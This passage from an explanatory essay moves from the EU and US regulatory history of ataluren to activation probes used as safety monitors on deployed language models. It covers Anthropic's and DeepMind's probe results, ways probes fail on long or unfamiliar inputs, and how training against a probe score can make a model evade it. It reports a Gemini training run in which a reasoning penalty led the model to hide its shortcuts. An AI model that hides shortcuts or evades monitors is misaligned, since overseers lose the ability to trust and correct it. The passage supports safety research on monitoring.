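The European Union conditionally authorised the drug for Duchenne in July 2014, under the name Translarna. The European Commission declined to renew the authorisation on 28 March 2025 because the drug's effectiveness remained unconfirmed (European Medicines Agency, *Translarna*). PTC Therapeutics (2025) noted that individual EU countries could still take their own measures, and Duchenne UK reported after the decision that the drug remained approved for use in Britain's National Health Service.

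PTC Therapeutics withdrew its US application for ataluren on 12 February 2026, after the Food and Drug Administration indicated that the data were unlikely to meet its standard for effectiveness (PTC Therapeutics, 2026). In its *Update to the U.S. Duchenne Community on the Ataluren (Translarna™) NDA Review* (2026), the company maintains that several trials demonstrated a benefit. At the end of March, Parent Project Muscular Dystrophy's *PTC Therapeutics Shares Updated Community Letter Regarding Ataluren* (2026) reported that the company expected supplies for existing US patients to last up to about six months.

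These trials do not settle the dispute about read-through, because a drug can cause some read-through and still produce too little protein to help a patient.

### Probes on deployed language models

AI companies use probes to detect requests for dangerous help. The main attraction is that probes need little extra computation, because the model computes its activations anyway. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a probe that reads all 46 layers of a mid-sized model, with 4,096 numbers per layer. It needs about 2 × 46 × 4,096 ≈ 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate language model with 4 billion parameters would need about 8 billion, or roughly 20,000 times as many.

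Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic built a monitor for conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes its response. If the score passes a threshold, a second classifier, made from a small language model, scores the exchange too, and the system combines the two scores.

A trial in December 2025 ran the monitor on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of all traffic to the second classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design that ran a language-model classifier on every exchange.

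Most refusals can be wrong even when the refusal rate is low. If only one exchange in 100,000 were dangerous, at least 49 of those 50 refusals would be mistakes. The second check is essential because a probe acting alone at the same threshold would block 5,500 exchanges.

Cunningham and colleagues also paid people to try to defeat the system. In about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious vulnerability, or 0.005 per thousand attempts, compared with 0.019 for the company's previous system. One case is too few to establish an improvement, because at the old rate there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

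Google DeepMind's monitor is designed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tested several designs on kinds of input that differed from the training data. Some prompts were close to a million tokens long.

| Monitor | Missed, short attacks | Missed, long attacks | Missed, attacks over several turns | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | False alarms, ordinary long prompts |
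|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 63.3% | 1.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 10.0% | 87.9% | 35.9% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 29.3% | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| Rolling-average probe, trained on short prompts | 8.6% | 3.0% | 26.3% | 0.7% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 13.5% | 0.3% | 0.7% |

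The linear probe's performance could have collapsed on long prompts even if the signal was still in the activations, because the probe averages its scores over every token. Suppose 100 tokens of a harmful request each score 5 and all other tokens score −1. The average is 2 in a prompt of 200 tokens, but almost exactly −1 in one of 900,000. The rolling-average probe averages over ten tokens at a time and takes the highest result, which is 5 in both prompts.

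Taking a maximum can cause false alarms on long prompts. If one harmless window in a million passes the threshold by chance, and windows are independent, about 59% of harmless prompts with 900,000 windows will trigger an alarm. One of Kramár and colleagues' designs, which used only the highest-scoring tokens, missed no long attacks but flagged 82% of ordinary long prompts. Training on long prompts was another solution, but it cost 22 times as much.

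The error rates also depend on the chosen threshold. Kramár and colleagues counted a false alarm on an ordinary prompt as ten times worse than a missed attack, so they accepted more misses. The best probes roughly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash overall at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost. Sending the 8% of prompts with the least certain probe results to Flash gave a lower error than either method alone, though the uncertainties were wide. The results informed the probes that Google now runs on public versions of Gemini.

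### When a stable association is enough

A monitor has to score dangerous exchanges higher than harmless ones. It can do this whether or not the model uses the signal, as long as the score correlates with danger in the traffic it will monitor. But the signal can explain the model's answer, and editing the signal can change that answer, only if the model uses the signal.

*Detection Without Correction* (2026) reports that probes could detect when a language model was about to hallucinate, or state something false as if it were true. But using the probes to steer the model's activations did not correct the errors in any of the seven models tested.

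This is only weak evidence that the models do not use the signal. Even if a model uses an internal sign of uncertainty, changing that sign cannot supply a fact the model lacks. The probe's direction may also be a poor one for steering the model, as the truth-probe study found for the features most aligned with its probe.

In every model above 410 million parameters, the model's confidence in its own output detected hallucinations at least as well as the probe did. *Detection Without Correction* therefore recommends probes mainly for decisions that must be made before the model writes anything, such as whether to look up documents.

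Even if monitors need only a stable association, a critic can doubt that the association will stay stable when the model does not depend on it. Suppose 90% of the harmful requests in the training data name a hacking tool, but only 2% of the harmless ones do. A probe that detects those names will do well in testing. If the company then gains many customers who work in computer security, and 60% of their harmless requests name such tools, the probe will wrongly flag that 60%. A probe that detects a benchmark's format can fail in the same way.

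Both companies saw signs of this problem. Kramár and colleagues' rolling-average probe wrongly flagged 6.7% of harmless cybersecurity questions, about ten times its rate on ordinary prompts. Cunningham and colleagues' probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than their separate classifiers did. The problem is not unique to probes, since Gemini 2.5 Flash wrongly flagged 14.1% of the same cybersecurity questions.

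If the model cannot behave harmfully without the signal, the signal must be present whenever the behaviour is, so the association between them is more secure. Use alone is a weaker guarantee, because a model with a redundant pathway can produce the behaviour while the monitored component is inactive, and a probe can misread a used signal on unfamiliar inputs. Evidence of use is a good reason to expect a monitor to generalise, but the monitor still needs to be tested on new kinds of input.

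Changing the model is also a risk, because training can rearrange its activations, and a direction fitted to one version may represent something else in the next. Cunningham and colleagues used activations from Claude Sonnet 4 in their early probe experiments and from Sonnet 4.5 in the final system. A classifier that uses only the text of an exchange avoids this problem, though it may still need updating when the model writes differently.

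### When the score enters training

A monitor that blocks a response changes what the user sees, but it leaves the model's weights alone. The relation between activations and score is the same for the next request. This is no longer true if developers train the model to lower its score. Training then minimises

task loss + β(w·h),

where w·h is the probe's score and β sets the strength of the penalty. Because the activations h depend on the model's weights, each training step tends to push them against w. The probe now has back-action.

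In the earlier network with two copies of a bit, suppose b = 1 leads to a bad action and the probe reads h₂, the copy that the output ignores. Training can set h₂ to zero without affecting performance on the task. The probe's score then falls to zero, but the network behaves exactly as before.

Reading h₁ instead is better but not safe. As the penalty shrinks h₁, the task loss can increase the output's weight on h₂, which still carries the bit, so the network may end up using h₂ while h₁ no longer carries the bit. An intervention before training would have correctly shown that the network used h₁, but that result would no longer apply. The penalty can also work as intended and make the network stop the bad action, especially if the task does not reward that action.

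The drug screen had a similar weakness. It selected compounds that gave a brighter signal, and one of them acted on luciferase. Training selects weights that give a lower score, and these can include weights that change what the score measures. Kramár and colleagues saw a small example of this when they used an automated search to generate test prompts. Some prompts scored well because they crashed the server and the scoring program counted a missing response as a success. The team fixed this by counting missing responses as failures.

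*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, published by Google in October 2026, describes a close parallel in which the readout was the model's written reasoning rather than a probe. During one training run, a penalty for taking shortcuts was applied to that reasoning by accident. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Counting only the open mentions would have overstated the improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it does not penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

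The size of the effect may differ for probes. A model's written reasoning becomes input for its later steps, so a penalty on the text also changes that input. A probe's score never returns to the model as input, but a penalty on the score acts directly on the activations.

Developers can keep a probe out of training and use it only for checking. If they then choose among several finished models by probe score, they still favour any model that happens to score low for the wrong reason, although the pressure is much weaker than in training. If the probe's score was used in training, fitting a new probe afterwards is a useful check. In the two-copy network, a new probe on both coordinates would find the bit again, wherever it had moved. But developers would need fresh examples of the bad action, identified without relying on the old probe.
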